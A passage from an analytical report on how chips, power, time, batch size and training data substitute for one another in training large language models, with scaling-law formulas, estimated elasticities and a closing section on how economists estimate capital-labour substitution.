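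Other measurements point to considerable fixed power. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, ran a matrix multiplication benchmark on 16 chips of each type. The memory clock stayed the same at every power limit, and the H100's memory drew 100 to 110 watts. Each extra 100 watts between 500 and 700 raised speed by only about 10 percent. The cube-root curve reproduces those steps if fixed power is 200 to 300 watts. *The 1/W Law* (2026), a study of energy use when language models answer users, puts the H100's idle power at 43 percent of its rating, or 300 watts. Idle power may differ from a busy chip's fixed power, but if the two are equal, σ is about 0.36.

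A developer can do the same work with less power by running more chips at lower clock speeds, but only in the upper part of a chip's frequency range. Afzal and colleagues measured four Nvidia chips, mostly on molecular simulations, and found that power rises linearly with frequency up to a transition point and faster beyond it. Below that point, voltage is at its lower limit, so slowing the clock no longer lowers it. Slowing it further wastes energy because the chip spreads its fixed power over less work.

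When work depends on memory, speed can instead drop sharply below a certain power limit. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, generated about 48 tokens per second at any limit from 400 to 600 watts, since they drew only about 420 watts. At 300 watts, their speed fell by a factor of 3.1, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400. The experiment generated text for one user at a time, but it is still relevant to training because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores.

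### The rest of the data centre

A developer's power limit applies to the whole site. Sevilla and colleagues count 1,700 watts for each H100, of which the chip uses 700. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* likewise puts the chips' share of power in AI data centres at about 40 percent. The power saved by slowing the chips therefore depends heavily on how far the other 1,000 watts falls. Cooling needs fall along with the heat, but servers and network switches have to run for every chip, whatever its speed.

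If none of the other 1,000 watts can be saved, capping an H100 at 400 watts lowers the total from 1,700 to 1,400 watts, so the same supply feeds 21 percent more chips. Each chip is 18 percent slower, so the site gains no output. With H200s, it would lose 21 percent of its output. If the other power fell in proportion to the chips' power, the site would get the full gains of 44 percent with H100s and 14 percent with H200s. The true figures lie between these extremes. In the formula for σ, p0 includes the power each chip needs from the surrounding equipment. With p0 at 1,000 of 1,700 watts, σ is 0.12 even if the chip itself has no fixed power.

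Nvidia engineers Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on whole systems with the B200, a 1,000-watt Blackwell chip. In *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, they report that lowering the clock alone reduced performance by 10 percent and the data centre's power use by only 5 percent. A site that did this and used the freed power to run more chips would produce about 5 percent less output. The engineers explain that the B200 already runs at an efficient point and that the rest of the system uses the same power at the lower clock.

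Their alternative, a setting called Max-Q, also reduces power to parts of the chip and its connections that the current workload barely uses. On four AI models, it lowered performance by 2 to 3 percent and the data centre's power use by 9 to 12 percent. By their calculation, a site with limited power could raise its output by 6 to 8 percent by adding chips.

| Change | Power counted | Speed per chip | Power per chip | Output from the same power |
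|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, limit cut from 700 to 400 W | chip only | −18% | −43% | +44% |
| H200, limit cut from 700 to 400 W | chip only | −35% | −43% | +14% |
| H100, same cut, other equipment unchanged | whole site | −18% | −18% | 0 |
| B200, lower clock only | whole site | −10% | −5% | −5% |
| B200, Max-Q setting | whole site | −2 to −3% | −9 to −12% | +6 to +8% |

The Max-Q result shows that 10 to 14 percent more chips bring 6 to 8 percent more output near the usual operating point. This gives the slope of the production function there but does not determine σ, which measures how quickly that slope falls as the site adds more chips. Nobody has published that measurement for a whole site.

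Reinforcement learning leaves more room to save energy, because groups of chips wait for one another. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found that Nvidia's default power management keeps chips near their top clock even when they are idle. With lower clocks, H100s and newer GB200s used 5 to 28 percent less energy per training token and lost less than 2 percent of their throughput. The largest saving came when 8 chips generated answers and 32 others trained on them. That run produced 39 percent more training tokens per watt of chip power, but only about 12 percent more per watt of site power if the other equipment kept drawing the same amount. When software searched for the right clocks during a run, the energy saving was at most 17 percent.

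Nvidia makes larger claims in its marketing, advertising up to 30 percent more chips on the same power at a 500-megawatt site. For text generation, it also reports cutting the power set aside for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts, and for a rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips from 136 to 101, with no loss of throughput. Those cuts make room for 39 and 35 percent more racks. If throughput per rack really stays the same, output rises in proportion to the number of racks, which is more than even σ = 1 would allow. This is possible because operators usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at once, and software can lend the unused power to other racks. The gain comes from using idle power rather than from substituting chips for power. Nvidia notes that sites devoted mainly to training can install fewer racks at first because their racks draw more power on average.

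The construction boom shows little sign of builders substituting chips for power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown by about 43 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware becomes 40 percent more efficient each year. Builders have gained from better chips but have not begun running chips slowly to save power.

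At the costs Sevilla and colleagues give for an H100, power is about 17 percent of what a developer spends on chips and power together, so one percent more power per chip raises that spending by about 0.17 percent. In the cube-root model, it raises output by 0.33 percent if none of the power is fixed and by 0.56 percent if 40 percent is fixed. Because output rises more than spending in both cases, a developer who can buy power freely will run every chip at its rated limit. A developer short of power can make up for some of it with extra chips. But a chip cannot use more power than its rated limit, so a developer short of chips cannot make up for them with extra power unless they change the type of chip.

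### Weaker chips and more power in China

US export controls bar Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's best chips, so many use Huawei's Ascend chips instead. The controls also offer a way to estimate σ. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared systems built with the two companies' chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, performs about 300 quadrillion FLOP per second and draws about 560 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 rack has 72 chips, performs about 180 quadrillion FLOP per second and draws about 145 kilowatts.

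Matching one Nvidia rack would therefore take about 230 Ascend chips and 336 kilowatts, which is 3.2 times as many chips and 2.3 times as much power. Huawei uses more of both inputs, so the comparison does not yield an elasticity between chips and power. The scarce input is advanced chip manufacturing, which Huawei replaces with more, weaker chips and the electricity to run them. Chips did not need less power per FLOP per second at any point. The exchange makes sense only for a developer who can get electricity more easily than the best chips.

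Despite abundant power, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is much smaller than the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Horinger, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If Horinger needs 2.3 times as much power per FLOP, it draws about 16 percent as much power. A gap that large suggests that the supply of chips limits the site more than electricity does, although Huawei may simply have planned a smaller site.

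### How long a run can last

A developer who is short of chips or power can run fewer chips for longer, but only until waiting stops being worthwhile.

Epoch AI analysed 38 language models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer once they last about nine months, which the trend would reach around May 2027 (90 percent interval August 2025 to September 2029).

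The limit comes from the cost of starting early. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting sooner allows a longer run, but it commits the developer to today's algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. Together these make waiting worth a growth rate of ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year. If g is this rate, a run of length T that ends on the release date has a value proportional to

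T·e^(−gT)

The first factor measures training time, and the second discounts for the older technology. Their product is largest at T = 1/g, which is 0.715 years (8.6 months) in Epoch AI's central estimate.

The best length for a training run depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Epoch AI's interval is 2x to 6x a year. At 2x, the best length is about 12 months, and at 6x it is 5.7 months. Epoch AI left out growing budgets, reasoning that a company can add newly bought chips to a run already in progress. It also assumes steady progress, although new chips and algorithms arrive in jumps.

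Value falls slowly as a run extends past the optimal 8.6 months. A run of 6 or 12 months is worth about 94 percent as much as the optimum, while a two-month run is worth only half as much. Yet frontier runs reportedly last only about two months, so developers must have reasons to finish early that this calculation leaves out. They face competition, and they may need the same chips for experiments and for serving users.

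A developer that extended a two-month run to 8.6 months could perform 4.3 times as many FLOP with the same chips and power. Within that range, the elasticity of substitution between time and either chips or power is 1. Beyond 8.6 months, more time still adds FLOP, but the finished model would be worse than one whose training started later on better technology.

### Steps and examples

Under the compute identity, one chip running for a hundred days equals a hundred chips running for one day. That is right for counting FLOP but not for training a model well, because training proceeds in steps, one batch after another. More chips allow larger batches, which make each update more accurate, but once an update is nearly as accurate as it can be, adding examples to the batch hardly improves it.

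McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. They estimated that the progress made in one step is

progress = maximum progress / (1 + B₀/B)

where B is the batch size and B₀ measures how much the training signal varies from one example to the next. The number of steps needed, S, is then S_min·(1 + B₀/B), where S_min is the number needed with unlimited batches. The number of examples, E, is S times B, which equals E_min·(1 + B/B₀), where E_min = S_min·B₀ is the number needed with very small batches. Subtracting 1 from each ratio leaves B₀/B and B/B₀, whose product is 1:

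(S/S_min − 1)·(E/E_min − 1) = 1

Multiplying this out and dividing by both ratios gives

S_min/S + E_min/E = 1

This is a CES function with ρ = −1, so the elasticity of substitution between steps and examples is exactly 0.5. Here the isoquant holds model quality constant, not FLOP. For a model of a given size, the number of examples represents total compute and the number of steps represents calendar time.

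When both terms are one half, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues call the batch size at this point the critical batch size. Larger batches reduce the number of steps further but require many more examples. Reaching 1.25 times the minimum number of steps takes 5 times the minimum number of examples, and reaching 1.1 times the minimum takes 11 times the examples.

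| Batch size relative to critical | Steps relative to minimum | Examples relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

The elasticity is different if the inputs are chips and time. Suppose each chip handles a fixed number of examples per step, so that the number of chips is proportional to the batch size. If k is the batch size divided by the critical batch size, the isoquant between steps and chips has

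σ = (k + 2)/(2(k + 1))

The elasticity of substitution between chips and time is 1 for very small batches, which agrees with the compute identity. It falls to 0.75 at the critical batch size and approaches 0.5 as batches grow. Quadrupling the chips from a tenth of the critical batch size makes a run about 3.1 times faster, while quadrupling them from the critical batch size makes it only 1.6 times faster and takes 2.5 times as many FLOP. A shortage of chips or power pushes developers towards smaller batches, where time replaces chips almost one for one. Developers with plenty of chips and little time are constrained by the limits of parallelism.

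McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, language models, Atari games and the video game Dota 2, where the critical batch size ranged from 20 to over 10 million. Most runs fitted the curve well. The derivation makes strong assumptions, including a simple optimizer (the rule that turns the training signal into updates) that developers of large language models rarely use. It also assumes developers tune the size of each update well, and it ignores the possibility that noise helps training. The critical batch size rose by a factor of ten or more during many runs, so no single value describes a whole run exactly.

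### Newer measurements of the critical batch size

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on two open language models, OLMo 1B and 7B. They took checkpoints from different stages of each model's training, trained each one for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and recorded the largest batch size that did not worsen the resulting model. This critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The two models gave similar results despite their difference in size.

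The low-compute estimate that McCandlish and colleagues proposed, based on the noise in the training signal, came out several orders of magnitude too low. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and uses the noise only as a guide to intuition. The 2018 definition sets the critical batch size at the point where a run uses twice the minimum number of examples, whereas Merrill and colleagues look for the largest batch with almost no waste. The 2018 definition would therefore give an even larger batch on the same models.

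Merrill and colleagues started training with small batches and used their measurements of the critical batch size to enlarge the batches as that size grew. Their OLMo 1B model reached a slightly lower loss in 43 percent fewer steps. With enough chips, a run like this could finish about 1.75 times as fast without using more tokens.

Developers have to extrapolate the critical batch size for larger runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets batch sizes with a law fitted by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch for a run of N training tokens is 22.91 × N^0.47 tokens. For the 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web, the law gives about 190 million tokens, three times the batch that Sevilla and colleagues assume when calculating their latency ceiling. The experiments that used the law covered only 1 billion to 152 billion tokens. Merrill and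 colleagues doubt whether the growth in critical batch size they observed within a run would produce such a law.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, objects to the 2018 formula itself. It implies that a run uses the fewest examples with a batch of one, whereas with AdamW, the usual optimizer, the best batch grows roughly with the 0.57 power of the number of training tokens. Very small batches waste data too, so a developer cannot always save FLOP by taking more steps. Schaipp proposes a law in which the loss has separate terms for model size, batch size M and steps K:

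loss = E∞ + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, E∞ is the loss that no amount of scale can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a fixed model size and loss, the last two terms must add up to a constant. If β and γ are equal, the tradeoff between batch size and steps is CES with σ = 1/(1 + β). Schaipp's fit to 246 training results implies a β of about 0.14 and a γ of about 0.18, which puts σ between 0.85 and 0.88. Schaipp also quotes a correction to the 2018 formula by von Rütte and colleagues, which raises the ratios for steps and batch size to a power α. The same algebra then gives σ = 1/(1 + α).

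The value near 0.86 lies between the 1 and 0.75 that the 2018 formula gives for chips and time at or below the critical batch size. But the fit behind it is questionable, because Schaipp's estimate of E∞ is about zero, which cannot be right for language, since no model can predict every next word. The law also predicts the best batch size much better than it predicts the loss at batch sizes far from the best. Schaipp's more robust finding is that batch sizes within a range of about a factor of four waste no more than 5 percent of compute. Inside that range, a developer can exchange chips for time with almost no extra compute.

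Better training methods keep reducing the minimum number of steps a training run needs. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, varied the batch size during a run and improved compute efficiency by 6 to 15 percent on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Alternatively, they could use larger batches to reach the same loss in far fewer steps. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that the optimizer Muon still trains well at much larger batch sizes than AdamW. Such improvements let a developer with many chips finish sooner, but they do not show that chips and time have become easier to exchange at a given distance from the minimum number of steps.

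## Trading data against computing power

More chips, power or time let a developer perform more FLOP, but the quality of the resulting model also depends on how much text it trains on. When output means model quality, the inputs are the number of parameters n and the number of training tokens d.

### The Chinchilla law as a CES function

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law is their fit to the final loss:

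loss = E + A/n^α + B/d^β

E is again the loss that no amount of scale can remove. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, with A/n^α coming from a model that is too small and B/d^β from too little text. Other researchers have adopted such sweeps of training runs to estimate production functions. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) did so for fine-tuning in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*.

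Training a model with n parameters on d tokens takes about 6nd FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. They recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the loss is lowest when developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute budget.

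If α = β, the law is a CES function. Raising the reducible loss to the power −1/α gives a measure of quality,

y = (A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−α))^(−1/α)

which has the CES form with ρ = −α. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens is

σ = 1/(1 + α)

The smaller the exponent, the closer σ comes to 1, which it never reaches because α is positive.

If the exponents α and β differ, σ depends on the mix of inputs and lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). Hao and Merrill derive the general expression, then average Hoffmann's two exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, to get σ = 0.76. The average gives the exact value at the compute-optimal run, which has the lowest loss for its compute. At that point, one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens reduce the loss equally, and the general expression simplifies to 2/(2 + α + β).

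### Newer estimates of the exponents

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of Hoffmann's data and found that the published exponents did not fit it well. Hao and Merrill list the corrected values, along with 2026 estimates for three newer model families. The table adds σ at the compute-optimal run.

| Estimate | α | β | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
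| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 2026, first family | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 2026, second family | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 2026, third family | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

With the exponents in the table, the elasticity of substitution σ stays between 0.73 and 0.85 for every possible mix of inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with scale as long as α and β are close.

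The form of the law is uncertain, as well as its exponents. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the law fits well when model size and data are in balance but misses by several percent when one is much scarcer than the other. Raising the sum of the two terms to a power k reduced the average error on their largest test runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. The extra power does not change the isoquants, so σ is still 1/(1 + α) when the two exponents are equal. But the refitted exponents differ, and at frontier scale the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs a hundredfold between the two laws.

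The older law of Kaplan and colleagues implies a lower σ, between 0.50 and 0.57, because its exponents are 1 for data and about 0.74 for parameters. However, d in that law is the size of the dataset, which a model may read many times, rather than the number of tokens processed, so the two values of σ measure different things.

### A minimum of two terms

Hao and Merrill use their σ of 0.76 as grounds for a further simplification. They replace the Chinchilla law with what they call the Leontief scaling law,

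quality = min(a·n^α, b·d^β)

where a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and data. They then model a monopolist that trains a model, sells its output by the token, and can charge more per token for a better model.

The minimum makes this problem tractable. A profit-maximising firm never pays for parameters or training tokens that add nothing to quality, so it sets the two terms equal. Its choice of model size then determines both the number of training tokens and the best number of tokens to sell, which leaves one unknown instead of three.

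As chips get cheaper, a firm short of compute trains larger models on more text. How fast its training spending grows depends on how quickly the price customers will pay levels off as quality rises. If that price rises with the logarithm of quality, which Hao and Merrill take as the default, spending grows at most in proportion to FLOP per dollar. If it rises in direct proportion to quality, spending can grow with the 1.86 power of FLOP per dollar.

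When a firm is short of data, its fixed number of tokens determines its model size. Its training FLOP then grow roughly with the square of the available data, and cheaper chips lower the training bill without changing the FLOP used. The firm can justify a larger model if it adopts methods that extract more from each token, and needs only a smaller one if it adopts methods that get more out of each parameter.

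Hao and Merrill compare these results with actual growth. Under their default assumption, a firm short of compute can profitably increase its training spending by a factor of at most 4.1 a year, so they conclude that the observed factor of 5 is too fast. But the 5 is growth in FLOP, while the 4.1 is growth in dollars. By their own figures, a dollar buys 1.37 times as many FLOP each year, so the observed growth in spending is a factor of about 3.6 a year, which is within the limit.

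They also conclude that if today's training runs are short of data, spending is growing too fast under any of their assumptions. This result depends on the corner in the minimum function. With σ = 0, a data-limited firm gains nothing from a larger model, however cheap the chips. Under the Chinchilla law it does gain, so it would buy more FLOP as their price fell. Setting σ = 0 is reasonable for a firm that can buy both inputs freely, since it stays near the balanced ratio anyway, but it is a poor guide to what a firm does when its data run out.

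### How much compute replaces missing data

To see how compute replaces data, start from a compute-optimal run with α = β = 0.35, close to the corrected exponents. Half of its reducible loss then comes from model size and half from data. Measured relative to this run, another run has the same loss if

½·n^(−0.35) + ½·d^(−0.35) = 1

and its compute is n × d. If the developer has half as many tokens, d^(−0.35) is 1.27. The model-size term must then fall to 0.73, which takes a model 2.5 times as large. With half the tokens and 2.5 times the parameters, the run needs 1.25 times the compute.

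| Data | Model size | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 1/5 | 57 | 11 |
| 1/6 | 360 | 59 |
| 1/7 | 42,000 | 6,000 |
| below 1/7.25 | impossible | impossible |

The last row shows the data floor, where the data term alone equals the whole original loss and no model, however large, can match that loss. This happens when d^(−0.35) = 2, at about 14 percent of the original data.

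The floor depends heavily on the exponent. With α = β = 0.2, near the newest estimates, it is at one thirty-second of the data, and quartering the data requires 1.7 times the compute instead of 4.1 times. The value of σ changes little, from 0.74 to 0.83. The bottom rows of the table are also the least certain, because they describe very large models trained on little text, where Videau and colleagues found the Chinchilla law least accurate. Their law also has a data floor, as does that of Kaplan and colleagues.

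The σ of 0.74 in this example is the elasticity between parameters and data. The elasticity between compute and data is different and changes along the isoquant. Substituting n = C/(6d), where C is compute, into the Chinchilla law gives

σ = 1/(1 + α(k + 1)/(k − 1))

where k is the data term of the loss divided by the model-size term. At the compute-optimal run k is 1 and σ is zero. Extra data is worthless there unless the developer also has extra compute, because at fixed compute more tokens mean a smaller model. After halving the data, σ is 0.44, after quartering it 0.64, and near the floor it approaches 0.74. A low σ at the start does not make the first cuts expensive, because σ measures how quickly the exchange rate worsens, and here the rate starts at zero. A CES function of compute and data with one constant σ would miss this pattern.

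The example also shows the effect of exceeding the data ceiling in the 2030 projection, which assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Using ten times the compute on the same data, all of it spent on a larger model, cuts the reducible loss by 28 percent, compared with 33 percent if there were enough extra text to stay in balance. At a thousand times the compute, the cuts are 46 and 70 percent. It is therefore reasonable to expect diminishing returns at the ceiling, but the first tenfold increase in compute beyond it reduces the loss almost as much as it would with balanced data.

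### Reading the same text again

So far each token has counted once, whereas the 2030 projection assumes several passes over the same text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the Chinchilla law to repeated data. For U distinct tokens and R extra passes over them, they replace d with an effective amount of data,

U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

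where R* is a fitted constant. The first extra pass is worth almost as much as fresh text, later ones are worth less, and the total never exceeds 1 + R* times the distinct tokens. In this formula repetition moves the data floor but never does harm.

Real models can get worse with repetition, because they start to memorise the text and predict new text less well. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens with up to 16 passes. They count repeated tokens as fresh but add a penalty to the loss, which in its simplest form is

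P·R·n/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per distinct token. Since larger models suffer more from repetition, a developer with a lot of compute should use a larger model and fewer passes.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice with 500 million tokens and 2e19 FLOP. The Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens counted as fresh, gave a model with 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and the Chinchilla law with the penalty gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The three models reached perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, respectively. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

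Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text directly, by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half after about

2.7 × (tokens processed per parameter)^0.24

passes, which is four to five passes for up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for 300.

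These results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate more or less repetition. With the data fixed at 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the distinct tokens grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 for ordinary web text. The fixed-data case applies to developers who have used most of the web while their models keep growing.

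Repeating data greatly reduces the compute needed to make up for a shortage of it. Suppose the developer in the example has a quarter of the original tokens and reads them four times. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, the effective data is 0.625 of the original. Matching the original loss then takes a model 1.8 times as large and 1.8 times the compute, compared with 4.1 times the compute without repetition. Replacing still more data with compute is harder because repeated tokens are worth less to larger models.

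The same measurements suggest that the 2030 data ceiling is too high. In that estimate, five passes over the data count as five times the data, but if repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, five passes are worth only three times the data. Since the ceiling grows with the square of the data, its middle value would fall from 3e30 to about 1e30 FLOP, still well above the power ceiling. This extrapolates from models with at most 2 billion parameters to runs more than a billion times larger.

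The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole dataset, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Using four well-spaced passes instead of fresh text raised it by about 0.01 at 20 tokens per parameter. Computer code tolerated less repetition than prose. Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass helped with eight or more passes and hurt with four or fewer.

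### Fixed data and growing compute

Chai and Xiong's fitted law implies that, for a given dataset, extra compute eventually stops helping. With 500 million distinct tokens, the loss was lowest for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes, and a larger model or more passes increased the loss. Other experiments suggest that this limit comes mostly from the training method. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the repetition penalty by about 70 percent.

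In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and placed no limit on compute. With the usual training method, loss fell no lower than 3.75 and rose again as they added passes over the data or parameters. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The best weight decay for the largest models was over 30 times the usual setting. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

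To reach 3.17 with the usual method, a developer would need 5.17 times as much data. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual method trained on 3.75 times as much data. The usual method here already uses the best number of passes over the data and the best model size, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

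Unlimited compute makes 200 million tokens as useful as several times that many, but not as useful as the whole web. Kim and colleagues estimate that with unlimited data all their methods would reach a loss of about 1.9, far below 3.17.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to use limited compute on a fixed dataset. With 100 million tokens, the method of Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 1e19 FLOP, and more compute raised the loss. Baron and colleagues increased weight decay with model size and the number of passes over the data, and used further compute for ensembles. Their loss fell with each increase in compute, from 3.27 at 1e19 FLOP to below 3.20 at 1e20.

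At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training on 100 million tokens takes only 3e15 FLOP. The largest run used over 30,000 times that much, and the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 0.07. A developer can keep substituting compute for data far past the point where earlier methods failed, but each further reduction in loss takes much more compute.

Under a rule given by Baron and colleagues, ensembling becomes worthwhile above about 1.4e4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For a run of 2e29 FLOP, ensembling is therefore worthwhile only with fewer than about 17 trillion distinct tokens, roughly a fiftieth of what 20 tokens per parameter would require. The rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so it is only a rough guide at this scale. It suggests that ensembling will matter less for general web text than for subjects where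 good text is scarce.

Kim and colleagues tested one such subject, mathematics, by continuing to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using several passes and an ensemble of eight. The ensemble averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison is biased toward the ensemble because the single model used the original training settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

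### Generated text and generated problems

Developers can also use compute to generate synthetic training data. The main risk is that a model trained on other models' output can lose the variety of real text and get worse. Kim and colleagues avoided this by mixing generated text with the original 200 million tokens. They trained eight models of 300 million parameters each, had the ensemble generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained on the original text alone and 3.32 for the ensemble.

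The improvement does not require a better teacher. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text, a new model of the same size still beat it, reaching about 3.43, even though the generated text cannot contain information about language that the first model did not get from the original tokens. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation in which the new model combines what the first one learned with what it learns itself from a different random start, much as an ensemble would. On this account, synthetic text helps the new model extract more from the same data, so it lowers the floor without removing it.

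Reinforcement learning on generated problems can add information that no text contained. A program or a model produces problems in mathematics or programming, and software checks the answers. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. The rules of Go determined who won each game, and the training data came from computation.

Reliable checks then replace text as the scarce input. They are easy to get for a formal proof or a program with tests, but much harder to get for a legal argument or a business plan. The Chinchilla exponents do not give σ for this kind of training because they describe a model's loss in predicting existing text, which can change little even as the model becomes much better at solving problems. Measuring σ here would require training runs that vary the number of distinct problems separately from the compute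 used on each.

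## How economists estimate substitution between capital and labour

Economists have been estimating the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour for more than sixty years, and writers on AI often use their estimates. The values of σ in the previous two sections came from chip measurements and from formulas fitted to training runs. Comparable data rarely exist for factories, so economists infer σ from what firms buy at different prices.

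### The regression

Let K be a firm's capital (its machines and buildings), L its labour, w the wage, and r the rental rate, which is the cost of using one unit of capital for a year. A firm that minimises its costs adjusts K and L until the last dollar spent on each adds the same output. Otherwise it could move a dollar from one to the other and produce more for the same money. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, so the ratio of labour's marginal product to capital's must equal w/r. For the CES function this condition is

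(s_L/s_K)·(K/L)^(1−ρ) = w/r

where s_L and s_K are the cost shares at the baseline. Taking logarithms, dividing by 1 − ρ and using σ = 1/(1 − ρ) gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

Economists can estimate σ as the slope of a straight line fitted to the log of capital per worker (K/L) against the log of the wage relative to the rental price of capital (w/r), using data from many firms, countries or years. If labour becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to capital and firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5.

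Two variants are common. One uses spending in place of quantities:

ln(rK/wL) = constant + (σ − 1)·ln(w/r)

In the example, spending on capital falls by about 5 percent relative to spending on labour, so the slope is about −0.5 and σ is again 0.5. The other variant uses the condition for a single input. For labour, it relates output per worker to the wage, with slope σ, and needs no data on capital. But it requires competitive product markets, because it compares the wage with the value of what the worker adds.

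### Estimates across countries

In 1961, Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow applied the labour condition to the same industries in different countries and found a strong positive correlation between output per worker and the wage. They concluded from the slopes that σ in manufacturing was typically below 1. Solow's follow-up study, *Capital, Labor, and Income in Manufacturing*, used 1956 data to estimate σ from differences between regions of the United States, where technology presumably varies less than between countries.

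Comparing countries can give the wrong σ because wages are high where production is efficient. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, 2021) trace this problem back to Nerlove (*Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, 1967). Suppose better methods let workers in one country produce twice as much as workers in another, and they also earn twice as much. Output per worker then doubles as the wage doubles, so the slope is 1 whatever the true σ.

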